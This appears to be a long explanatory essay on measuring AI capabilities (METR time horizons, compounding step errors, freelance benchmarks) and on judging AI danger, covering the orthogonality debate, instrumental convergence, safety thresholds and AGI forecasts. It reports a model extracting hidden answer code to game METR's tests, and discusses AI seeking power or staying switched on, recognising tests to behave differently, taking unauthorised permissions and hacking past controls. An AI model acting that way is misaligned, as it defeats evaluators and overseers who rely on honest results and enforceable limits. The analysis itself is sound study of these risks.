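A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a person. It does not measure how long an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

A model's success can also vary widely from task to task when its overall rate is 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company with a recurring task of that length may find that the model nearly always succeeds at it or nearly always fails. The company can learn a lot by running the task a few times.

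METR times skilled people who are new to the project, so an employee who knows the code well might need much less than 12 hours for a 12-hour task. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a program that can check the result, while most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was scored as a whole.

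Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR found that they were similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen, partly because the models had poor visual perception. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about two minutes. Newer models are much better at computer use, so the ratio may be smaller now, but we still can't assume that a horizon measured on software tasks applies to bookkeeping.

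Even for software, the measurements are rough. Metavert gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those, and the other 26 times are estimates.

The choice of curve matters as well. In an analysis published in March, METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only added successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. In the original data, the model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve slope more gently, lowering the predictions for short tasks and raising them for long ones. When METR instead left out publicly available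 tasks, the 50% horizon fell to seven hours and 11 minutes.

These problems matter less for METR's main purpose, which is tracking progress over years. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so a twofold error hardly changes the trend. The same error is a bigger concern for a manager who wants to know whether a model can do a six-hour task.

Cheating is a newer difficulty. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) describes the model extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, among other tricks. If METR counts these attempts as failures, Sol's 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The first figure is probably the most relevant to employers, because they don't want to pay for software that only appears to pass its tests.

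METR's page had no figure for Astra or any other recent leading model when Metavert checked it in October. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a figure of probably 15 to 40 minutes, but that is for Astra answering without writing out any reasoning. The gap between that figure and Opus 4.6's 12 hours therefore doesn't show that Astra is the weaker model.

### Twenty steps at 95%

Many jobs consist of steps that all have to go right. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 20 steps is

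$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

To complete the whole job 95% of the time, a system would need to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time, so a model that seems excellent when demonstrated on one step can disappoint in a long process.

"Independent" means that failing at one step makes failure at the others no more or less likely. Without that assumption, an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps could complete anywhere from 0% to 95% of its 20-step jobs. It completes 95% if all the failures fall on the same 5% of jobs, perhaps because those customers' files are in an unusual format. It completes none if every job has exactly one failure somewhere in its 20 steps.

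An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. An agent that misreads an account number in step two may do the next 18 steps perfectly on the wrong account. But if the agent notices every failed step and gets one more independent try at it, its chance of success at each step rises to 99.75%, and its chance of completing the job rises to 95%. If it notices only half of its failures, its chance of completing the job is about 59%. An agent's ability to notice its own mistakes can therefore matter as much as its ability to avoid them.

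### How errors clustered on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions come in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group require the same skill and differ only in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses.

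The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, and the original GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%.

GPT-6 Astra's results also show that multiplying probabilities is safe only when errors are independent. Astra answered 96.8% of questions correctly on one try. If its errors were independent, its chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be about 59%, but the actual figure was 83.4% because it tended to fail repeatedly on the same few questions. For the same reason, repeated tries helped much less than they would have with independent errors. Astra failed all four of its tries on about 2% of questions, whereas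 with independent errors at least one try would almost always be correct.

By contrast, a model that failed one question in a group of four was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the other three. If the failures had been unrelated, Gemini 4 Carbon would have answered all four correctly 77.4% of the time, and it actually did so 80.5%. A tester who wants to find a model's weak points should therefore try several versions of a task instead of running one version many times.

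Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. This makes the exam harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be, so the 85.8% is not an estimate of how reliable models are at easy work in general. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, and nobody tested whether a person could answer 16 in a row.

About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. More reasoning did little to improve performance on vision tasks. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the stricter measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for vision. A firm that wants a model to add up invoices may get better results by paying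 for more reasoning, but if the model misreads the scanned numbers, the firm would do better to give it the original data.

As with ChatGPT on school mathematics, different tasks were hard for people and for models. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

### Freelance projects and research tasks

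Tests of paid work avoid some of this guesswork. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

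OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and this is close to the kind of evidence that definition requires, though freelance projects are only a small part of the economy. It is also strong evidence of progress, because the standard is a professional's work on a paid job. Astra's score was about half its 41.4% on AutomationBench, so two tests of practical work can give quite different impressions of the same model.

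OpenAI has reported similar figures for its own research staff. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

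The average depends on the mix of tasks, so a reader at another company should ignore it and look at the result for the kind of task closest to their own.

Completing a task with human help is different from completing it alone. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, so someone had to be available to step in. Fortune (2026) describes those hours as the time the agents took, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* as the estimated time a person would need. Because agents usually work several times faster than people, Fortune's reading would imply much larger tasks.

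### Selection, checking and cost

OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give to agents. If they kept for themselves the tasks they expected agents to fail, the 46% overstates how agents would do on all the work of that length. As researchers come to trust agents, they may also give them harder tasks, so the success rate could stay flat while the agents improve. The Remote Labor Index avoids both problems by giving every agent projects that its organizers chose. But freelance projects usually have a brief and a finished product, unlike much of an employee's work.

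A success rate also doesn't show whether using the system saves money. Suppose a client has an AI attempt a project, pays somebody to check the result, and hires a freelancer if it isn't good enough. If *A* is the cost of the AI, *C* the cost of checking, *H* the freelancer's fee and *p* the AI's success rate, the client saves money on average when

$$A+C<pH$$

For a $500 project and a success rate of 41.3%, the AI and the checking together must cost less than about $207 for the client to save money. At the October 2025 success rate of 2.5%, the limit would have been $12.50. A system that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore be worth using if its work is cheap to check, as with a logo that the client can judge at a glance. If checking a financial model takes half as long as building one, the checking costs about $250, and the client would lose money even if the AI were free.

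This calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure. If some get through, the client also has to allow for the damage they do. METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious or hard to detect. It also warns that doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double the amount of work it can take over. The model may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer.

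OpenAI's figures illustrate how hard the benefits are to measure. In October, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, and researchers who used Codex more tended to run more of them. But eWeek notes that available computing power had also grown substantially, so it's hard to say how much of the increase came from the agents. The number of experiments also doesn't measure how many discoveries they produced.

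Results also go out of date within months. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so a company that tried agents in the spring and gave up has good reason to try again. But agents may not have improved at the same rate on that company's task. Between Sol and Astra, released about two months apart, scores on Terminal-Bench Science rose from 22.4% to 64.6%, while scores on another science test, LifeSciBench, rose from 59.9% to 60.3%.

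### How to write a capability statement

A good capability statement names the system, the task, the conditions, the success rate and the date. The table below rewrites three common kinds of claim:

| Loose claim | Capability statement |
|---|---|
| "Astra can use a computer." | In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, at its best reasoning setting, earned 72.6% of the available credit on the offline tasks in OSWorld 2.0. |
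| "Claude can work for 12 hours." | METR's 2026 data give Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% chance of completing a self-contained software task that takes a skilled person about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 61 hours. |
| "AI can do freelancers' jobs." | In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort, did at least as well as a professional on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. |

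Each statement is longer than the claim it replaces, but a reader can check it and see what it leaves out. The second, for example, doesn't cover legal work or people who already know the project. Writers most often drop the conditions, including any help from a person.

The form also works for a company's own trials. Suppose an insurer wrote, "In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, using our claims software at medium effort, filled in 46 of 50 forms correctly on the first try. We drew the forms at random from October's claims, and an experienced clerk checked every field." If October's claims included no handwritten forms, a colleague could tell that the trial hadn't tested them. With only 50 forms, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%, so the insurer should report the count as well as the percentage. It should also repeat the trial when it changes the model,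 the software or the type of claim.

Claims that AI can't do something should likewise include the date and the measured result. "AI can't do freelance work" was a fair summary of the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 but was badly wrong 13 months later, while it is still true that the best agent tested in October 2025 matched a professional on 2.5% of the projects.

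## Judging danger from specific capabilities

Arguments about whether AI is dangerous often turn into arguments about whether it is intelligent. Some people dismiss a risk because today's systems aren't "really" intelligent, while others expect disaster because the systems are intelligent or soon will be. The main philosophical argument that AI could be catastrophic also depends on the word "intelligence", and two philosophers think the argument works only if the word is used in two different senses.

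### Two senses of intelligence in the case for catastrophe

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. It has two premises:

- The singularity claim: people could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they wouldn't be able to control it.
- The orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

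If both are true, a superintelligent AI might have goals that are fatal to people, and nobody could stop it. The usual example is an AI that turns everything on Earth, including the people who built the AI, into paperclips because making paperclips is its only goal.

Müller and Cannon accept each premise, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, it means what people have, but much more of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. In the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, intelligence means only skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon call these *general* and *instrumental* intelligence. If a word changes meaning between an argument's premises, the argument equivocates and its conclusion doesn't follow.

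| Meaning of "intelligence" | Singularity claim | Orthogonality thesis |
|---|---|---|
| General in both | True | Doubtful, since the AI could question its goals |
| Instrumental in both | Doubtful, since the AI might never look beyond its task | True |
| General in the claim, instrumental in the thesis | True | True, but the conclusion doesn't follow |

People can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that a pleasant afternoon matters more than winning. A mind that exceeds ours in almost every domain should be able to do this too, and might decide on moral grounds to stop making paperclips.

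A program with only instrumental intelligence wouldn't question its goal, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it could threaten humanity. A chess program can beat any person without knowing about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing its opponents would help it win. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can look that far beyond the game would never wonder whether winning is worth killing for.

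They don't conclude that AI is safe. Very capable instrumental AI could still do great damage if people design or use it badly.

### Whether the charge of equivocation succeeds

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. All the reasoning in the paperclip story serves the goal of making paperclips, including any reasoning about power switches and human intentions. The AI could also reflect on its goal, but it would need a standard for comparing goals, and the only one it has is its present goal. If it considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each leads to, so in most situations it would keep the goal it has.

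Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip-maximizing AI takes up ecosystem preservation, and offer 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maximizer would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, therefore separates two versions of the thesis. Under the strong version, nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. Under the weak version, this need only be possible in some environment. The case for catastrophe doesn't need the strong version, but it does require that a dangerous combination can last in our own world.

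Understanding ethics wouldn't necessarily change the AI's behavior. It might correctly work out that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments and do it anyway, because its goal is to make paperclips. Moral knowledge would stop it only if three disputed claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and an agent that discovers them must act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

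*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends a similar view. It argues that a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would act accordingly. But the paper still gives the orthogonality thesis a nearly 50% chance of being true, so its argument offers little reassurance. If catastrophe has a 20% chance when the thesis is true and none when it is false, a 50% chance that it is true leaves a 10% risk. Acting on objective morality might also be bad for humans. Bostrom considers the possibility that it would require turning all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure, which is unlikely to be human brains.

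Dung reaches a conclusion similar to Häggström's in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*. A superintelligence could know what is right and be able to revise its goals, but it would usually have no reason to revise them. Similarly, a footballer who wants the team to win has a reason not to start supporting the other side, since that would make the team less likely to win.

All this applies most clearly to an agent that already has one fixed goal. Häggström admits that the reply is somewhat circular, because the Tall Order, if true, would mean that such goals don't last in very intelligent agents. People don't obviously have a single final goal. Someone who wants to be rich, kind and admired can use one of these aims to criticize another, and an AI with a mixture of aims might do the same. Neither meaning of "intelligence" settles whether training produces a fixed goal or a mixture, which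 is an empirical question.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values were never separate, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true of organisms, but it doesn't make their values kind. The values that shape a wolf's intelligence, for example, also lead it to kill deer.

The charge of equivocation succeeds against careless versions of the argument but not the best one. *General purpose intelligence*, a defense of the orthogonality thesis, concedes that "intelligence" has too many connotations and uses it to mean the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. With that meaning, one can rewrite both premises without the word:

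- People may build an AI so good at achieving goals in the real world that they can't stop it.
- Being that good at achieving goals doesn't guarantee that the goals are harmless.

Such an AI could therefore be catastrophic, and the argument now uses its terms in the same sense throughout. Müller and Cannon are right that the skill has to be broad. But breadth lets an AI question its goals without necessarily giving it a motive to change them, just as a con artist may fully understand how much the victim will suffer and still have no wish to stop.

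The repaired argument shows that a very capable AI could have harmful goals, but not that it probably will. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people also equivocate in a different way, by moving from this theoretical possibility to a stronger claim, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI. Estimating that chance requires evidence about particular systems.

### Intelligence and power

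The claim that nobody could stop such an AI assumes that a highly capable AI would also be powerful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question this assumption in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), where they use "power" to mean the ability to change one's environment. Modern people are biologically similar to ancient ones, but their better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Similarly, an extremely capable AI could have very little power if it had no money, passwords or permission to act.

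Narayanan and Kapoor trust limits on what AI systems control more than efforts to make sure that a very powerful one has good goals. They favor methods that organizations already use on people and machines, such as restricted permissions, audits and monitoring. They also expect some abilities to have a ceiling. For example, they predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

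People who expect intelligence to bring power can cite the same history, because knowledge and tools are products of intelligence, and chimpanzees have developed no comparable technology. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could start an intelligence explosion. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, such a machine would also have a motive to seek power, since an agent can usually get more of whatever it ultimately wants by having more resources and staying switched on.

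An AI may not have to seize power, however, because people have reasons to give it power. An agent that can't open files or run programs is fairly safe but not very useful. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told prospective investors it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the company's research.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a high score doesn't put an AI in control of anything, and that whoever sets its permissions also determines much of the risk. But permissions protect people only as long as somebody enforces them and the AI can't bypass them, and an AI that is good at hacking may be able to.

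### Three inferences from the label

People often go straight from the term "AGI" to a conclusion about what will happen. To get there properly, they need premises about what the system can do, what it tends to do, what it has access to and how widely it operates. The table shows what three common inferences leave out:

| Missing premise | "It's not AGI, so it's not dangerous" | "It's AGI, so it will seek control" | "It's AGI, so it will replace workers" |
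|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Nothing short of AGI has an ability that can do serious harm | It can carry out long plans and get past safeguards | It can do whole jobs reliably, not just some of the tasks |
| Propensity | Neither the system nor its users will try to cause harm | It has lasting goals and pursues power to achieve them | It does what employers ask without constant supervision |
| Access | It can't reach anything important | It can get money, computers or human helpers, and people can't cut it off | It has the data, tools and legal permission the job requires |
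| Scale | Any harm stays small enough to repair | It acts fast enough, or in enough copies, to overcome resistance | It costs less than workers, and demand doesn't grow enough to keep them employed |

The inference from "not AGI" to "not dangerous" is the weakest of the three. A system needs only one harmful ability to be dangerous if its user supplies the intention, access and money.

Inferring that a capable system will seek control confuses capability with propensity. A locksmith can open your front door but probably won't do it without your permission. Evaluators can measure a capability by telling a system to do its best, but to measure a propensity, they have to give the system an opportunity to act without telling it to do so. GPT-4o's unexpectedly cautious bets show how hard it is to predict a system's choices.

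Instrumental convergence is a good reason to worry about a system that pursues lasting goals, but many definitions of AGI don't require such goals. In a Nature comment, Chen and colleagues called language models generally intelligent while accepting that they don't form independent goals. A mediocre system that keeps taking extra permissions without authorization needs watching, whether or not people call it AGI. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than bad behavior, because a capable system may recognize the test and behave differently elsewhere.

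Whether AI puts people out of work depends on economics as well as on what the AI can do. Suppose AI halves the labor needed to translate a page. An agency with ten translators then needs only five for the same amount of work, but if lower prices double its orders, it still needs all ten. Jobs also aren't safe just because a system isn't AGI. Automatic elevators do only one thing, and they put elevator operators out of work.

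### Hacking as a narrow danger

A computer program needs little generality to be dangerous. In May 2017, WannaCry, malicious software that nobody would call intelligent, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locked their files and demanded payment. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The intention to attack came from WannaCry's makers. The program used a stolen technique for breaking into Windows computers, and spread by copying itself to machines whose owners hadn't installed a security update.

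AI can make attacks like this easier to develop. Astra's 39.0% success rate at attacking recently discovered vulnerabilities would be terrible for filling in tax forms, but an attacker may need only one success. If somebody tries ten vulnerabilities and the results are independent, the chance that at least one attack works is

$$1-0.61^{10}\approx 0.993$$

A capability can become dangerous well before it is reliable enough for ordinary work. Failed attempts often have little consequence for an attacker, while an office that uses AI to fill in forms has to find and correct each bad one. However, the results of repeated attempts may not be independent, and a working attack on a piece of software is only one step toward breaking into a well-defended network.

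Defenders can use the same ability to decide which weaknesses in their own software to fix first. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on who gets access first and how quickly people install the fixes, and a benchmark score doesn't measure either.

### Thresholds instead of a label

Several AI companies have safety frameworks that describe specific capabilities that could lead to severe harm and set out what the company plans to do when a model reaches them. Using these frameworks doesn't require deciding whether a model is AGI. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model has "High" cybersecurity capability if it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model could meet this threshold even if it performed very poorly at everything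 else.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Zinner describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is close to Toner's milestone of fully automated AI research. The other is a doubling of the pace of model improvement, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before.

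A doubling counts only if AI's contribution to research, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly explains a substantial part of it. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The baseline is demanding because Anthropic compares the current pace with both the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI and the pace it would expect without that help. Faster progress matters for safety because it leaves developers and outsiders less time to find problems in one model before the next arrives.

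Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the research process 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, perhaps because researchers still have to wait for training runs. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

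$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/12}$$

With *s* at 55%, the result is about 2, so someone could feel 12 times faster at a company that is progressing only twice as fast, even if the estimate of 12 is right. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. It didn't try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describe how much the estimate depends on the method:

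| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it |

Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. But newer unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October to AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

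Headlines can make the finding sound broader than it is. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and much of the evidence comes from problems with clear answers. It is still uncertain how far the gains extend to choosing a good research question.

Anthropic's own assessment changed over the same months. In its public August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, was less definite, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it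 hadn't. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued from METR's later findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

On November 9, Anthropic published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the document was about a single model and the investor statement was about where the company's research is heading.

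Counting expected progress is sensible because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for proof may act too late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts and most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment, a situation METR itself called less than ideal.

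Outside review has still been useful. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey and didn't account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research at an earlier stage.

Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. According to Zinner, the company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behavior by both people and AI systems, and test its models' alignment systematically. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version, welcomed the greater transparency but noted that the system still relied largely on self-reporting.

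Some readers drew a much larger conclusion from METR's findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that if AI begins to improve itself this soon, it will probably kill everyone, though developers could still choose to stop. The findings make it more likely that very capable systems will arrive soon, but they don't show that those systems would kill people, which also depends on the systems' propensities and on what people let them control. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, even though it thought the acceleration threshold had plausibly been crossed.

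### Dangers that come from breadth

A list of separate thresholds may miss dangers that come from breadth. Müller and Cannon's chess program is harmless, however well it plays, because it can't think about anything except chess. But a system that is fairly good at hacking, deceiving people and moving money might combine these skills to rob a bank, even if it is below the threshold for each. It might trick an employee into revealing a password, use the password to enter the bank's network, and hide what it steals. A list also covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and a broad system can do many things they didn't think of.

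Evaluators can catch some of these combinations by testing whole operations, such as by putting a system in a copy of a company's network, with simulated employees and accounts, to see how far it gets. Companies can also set thresholds for outcomes, as Anthropic does for the pace of research. That pace can double through any mixture of abilities. But an outcome may become visible only after the abilities behind it have been in use for months.

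These methods can't cover a danger that nobody has imagined, which is a good reason to give new systems access gradually and watch what they do with it. A system that does well on many unrelated tests also calls for a wider search for dangers than one that only plays chess. But adding "AGI" to the list wouldn't help much, since the company would still have to decide which systems qualify and what to protect against.

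Any threshold is also useful only if tests can detect when a system reaches it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A company that says its model is below a threshold should therefore show that its tests would have detected a model above it.

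## Writing forecasts, contracts and laws about general intelligence

Forecasts, bets, contracts and laws are harder to write than a company's own safety threshold, because people who want different answers have to agree on whether an event has happened. A company usually decides for itself whether it has reached its threshold. The term AGI has worked poorly in them. Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, OpenAI and Microsoft eventually removed the term from their contract, and the main AI laws don't use it.

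### Two wordings in one survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey described near-total automation in two ways. One question, which 1,714 people answered, was about "high-level machine intelligence", reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, which 774 people answered, was about "full automation of labor", reached when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury duty.

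The combined forecast gave the first milestone a 50% chance by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116. (These years are often called medians, but the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found where the average reached 50%.)

An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecast dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, though a similar gap appeared in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. The occupations question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem further off. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work only when they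 read "occupations".

The forecasts also depended on the answer format. Some respondents gave a probability for several fixed years, while others gave a year for several fixed probabilities. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away in the first group and 17 years away in the second. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the year AI researchers expect AGI is therefore quoting an average of these two results, for only one of the two wordings.

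Respondents also seem to have been too cautious about mathematics. They gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. OpenAI's internal model solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in about three years. One early success doesn't refute a forecast that allowed for a wide range of dates. But respondents most often chose computing and mathematical jobs when naming an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the 2116 forecast.

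### Newer forecasts with other targets

The newest comparable survey is the eighth wave of LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that surpasses the top 10% of experts at 90% of nonphysical work while costing no more than five times as much as a person. The median forecast for its arrival was 2050.

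The similarity to 2047 doesn't show that opinion has stayed the same, because LEAP asked different people about a different event. Its definition is easier to meet in some ways, since it leaves out physical work and a tenth of all other work and allows AI to cost more than people, but harder in another, since the AI has to beat top experts. The panel also answered before the mathematical results of the fall.

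Lee contrasts LEAP with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last of its nine predictions for the following 12 months reads "AGI 2027" and includes no conditions to grade it by. The report grades its own predictions, counting all of a prediction's conditions and not just the easiest, and judged that two of the previous year's ten were right, five partly right and three wrong.

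Even an odd definition makes a forecast easier to grade. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this forecast "mostly false" and adds that AI's jagged profile makes it hard to evaluate. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet on AGI by the end of 2025, defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as Taelin. Few people would accept that definition, but the verdict on the forecast was simply "false".

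Two forecasts from November 2026 seem to contradict each other mainly because they are about different milestones. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

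Both could be right, since an AI could be an excellent AI researcher in 2028 and still be unable to run a hospital. Patel makes a similar distinction in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) and calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work.

Patel and Erdil disagree about what happens next. Patel argues that much of AI research resembles the mathematics AI is already good at, because it rewards persistence, ideas from neighboring fields and results that a computer can test. Once AI can do this research, Patel expects progress to speed up so much that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep finding large gains with a fixed supply of computing power and data, and puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10% to 20%.

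Forecasts can be compared directly only when they are about the same event. One such event, in Patel's summary of the debate, is AI becoming more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance of this at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. They do disagree, but less than Erdil's date of 2040 and Kokotajlo's expectation of superintelligence in 2027 would suggest.

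Changing one word can change what a forecast predicts. On an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil was forecasting AI that could do "literally everything" a remote worker does. Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that forecasting AI that does most of what a remote worker does would be a different forecast.

### How a question can resolve without the event

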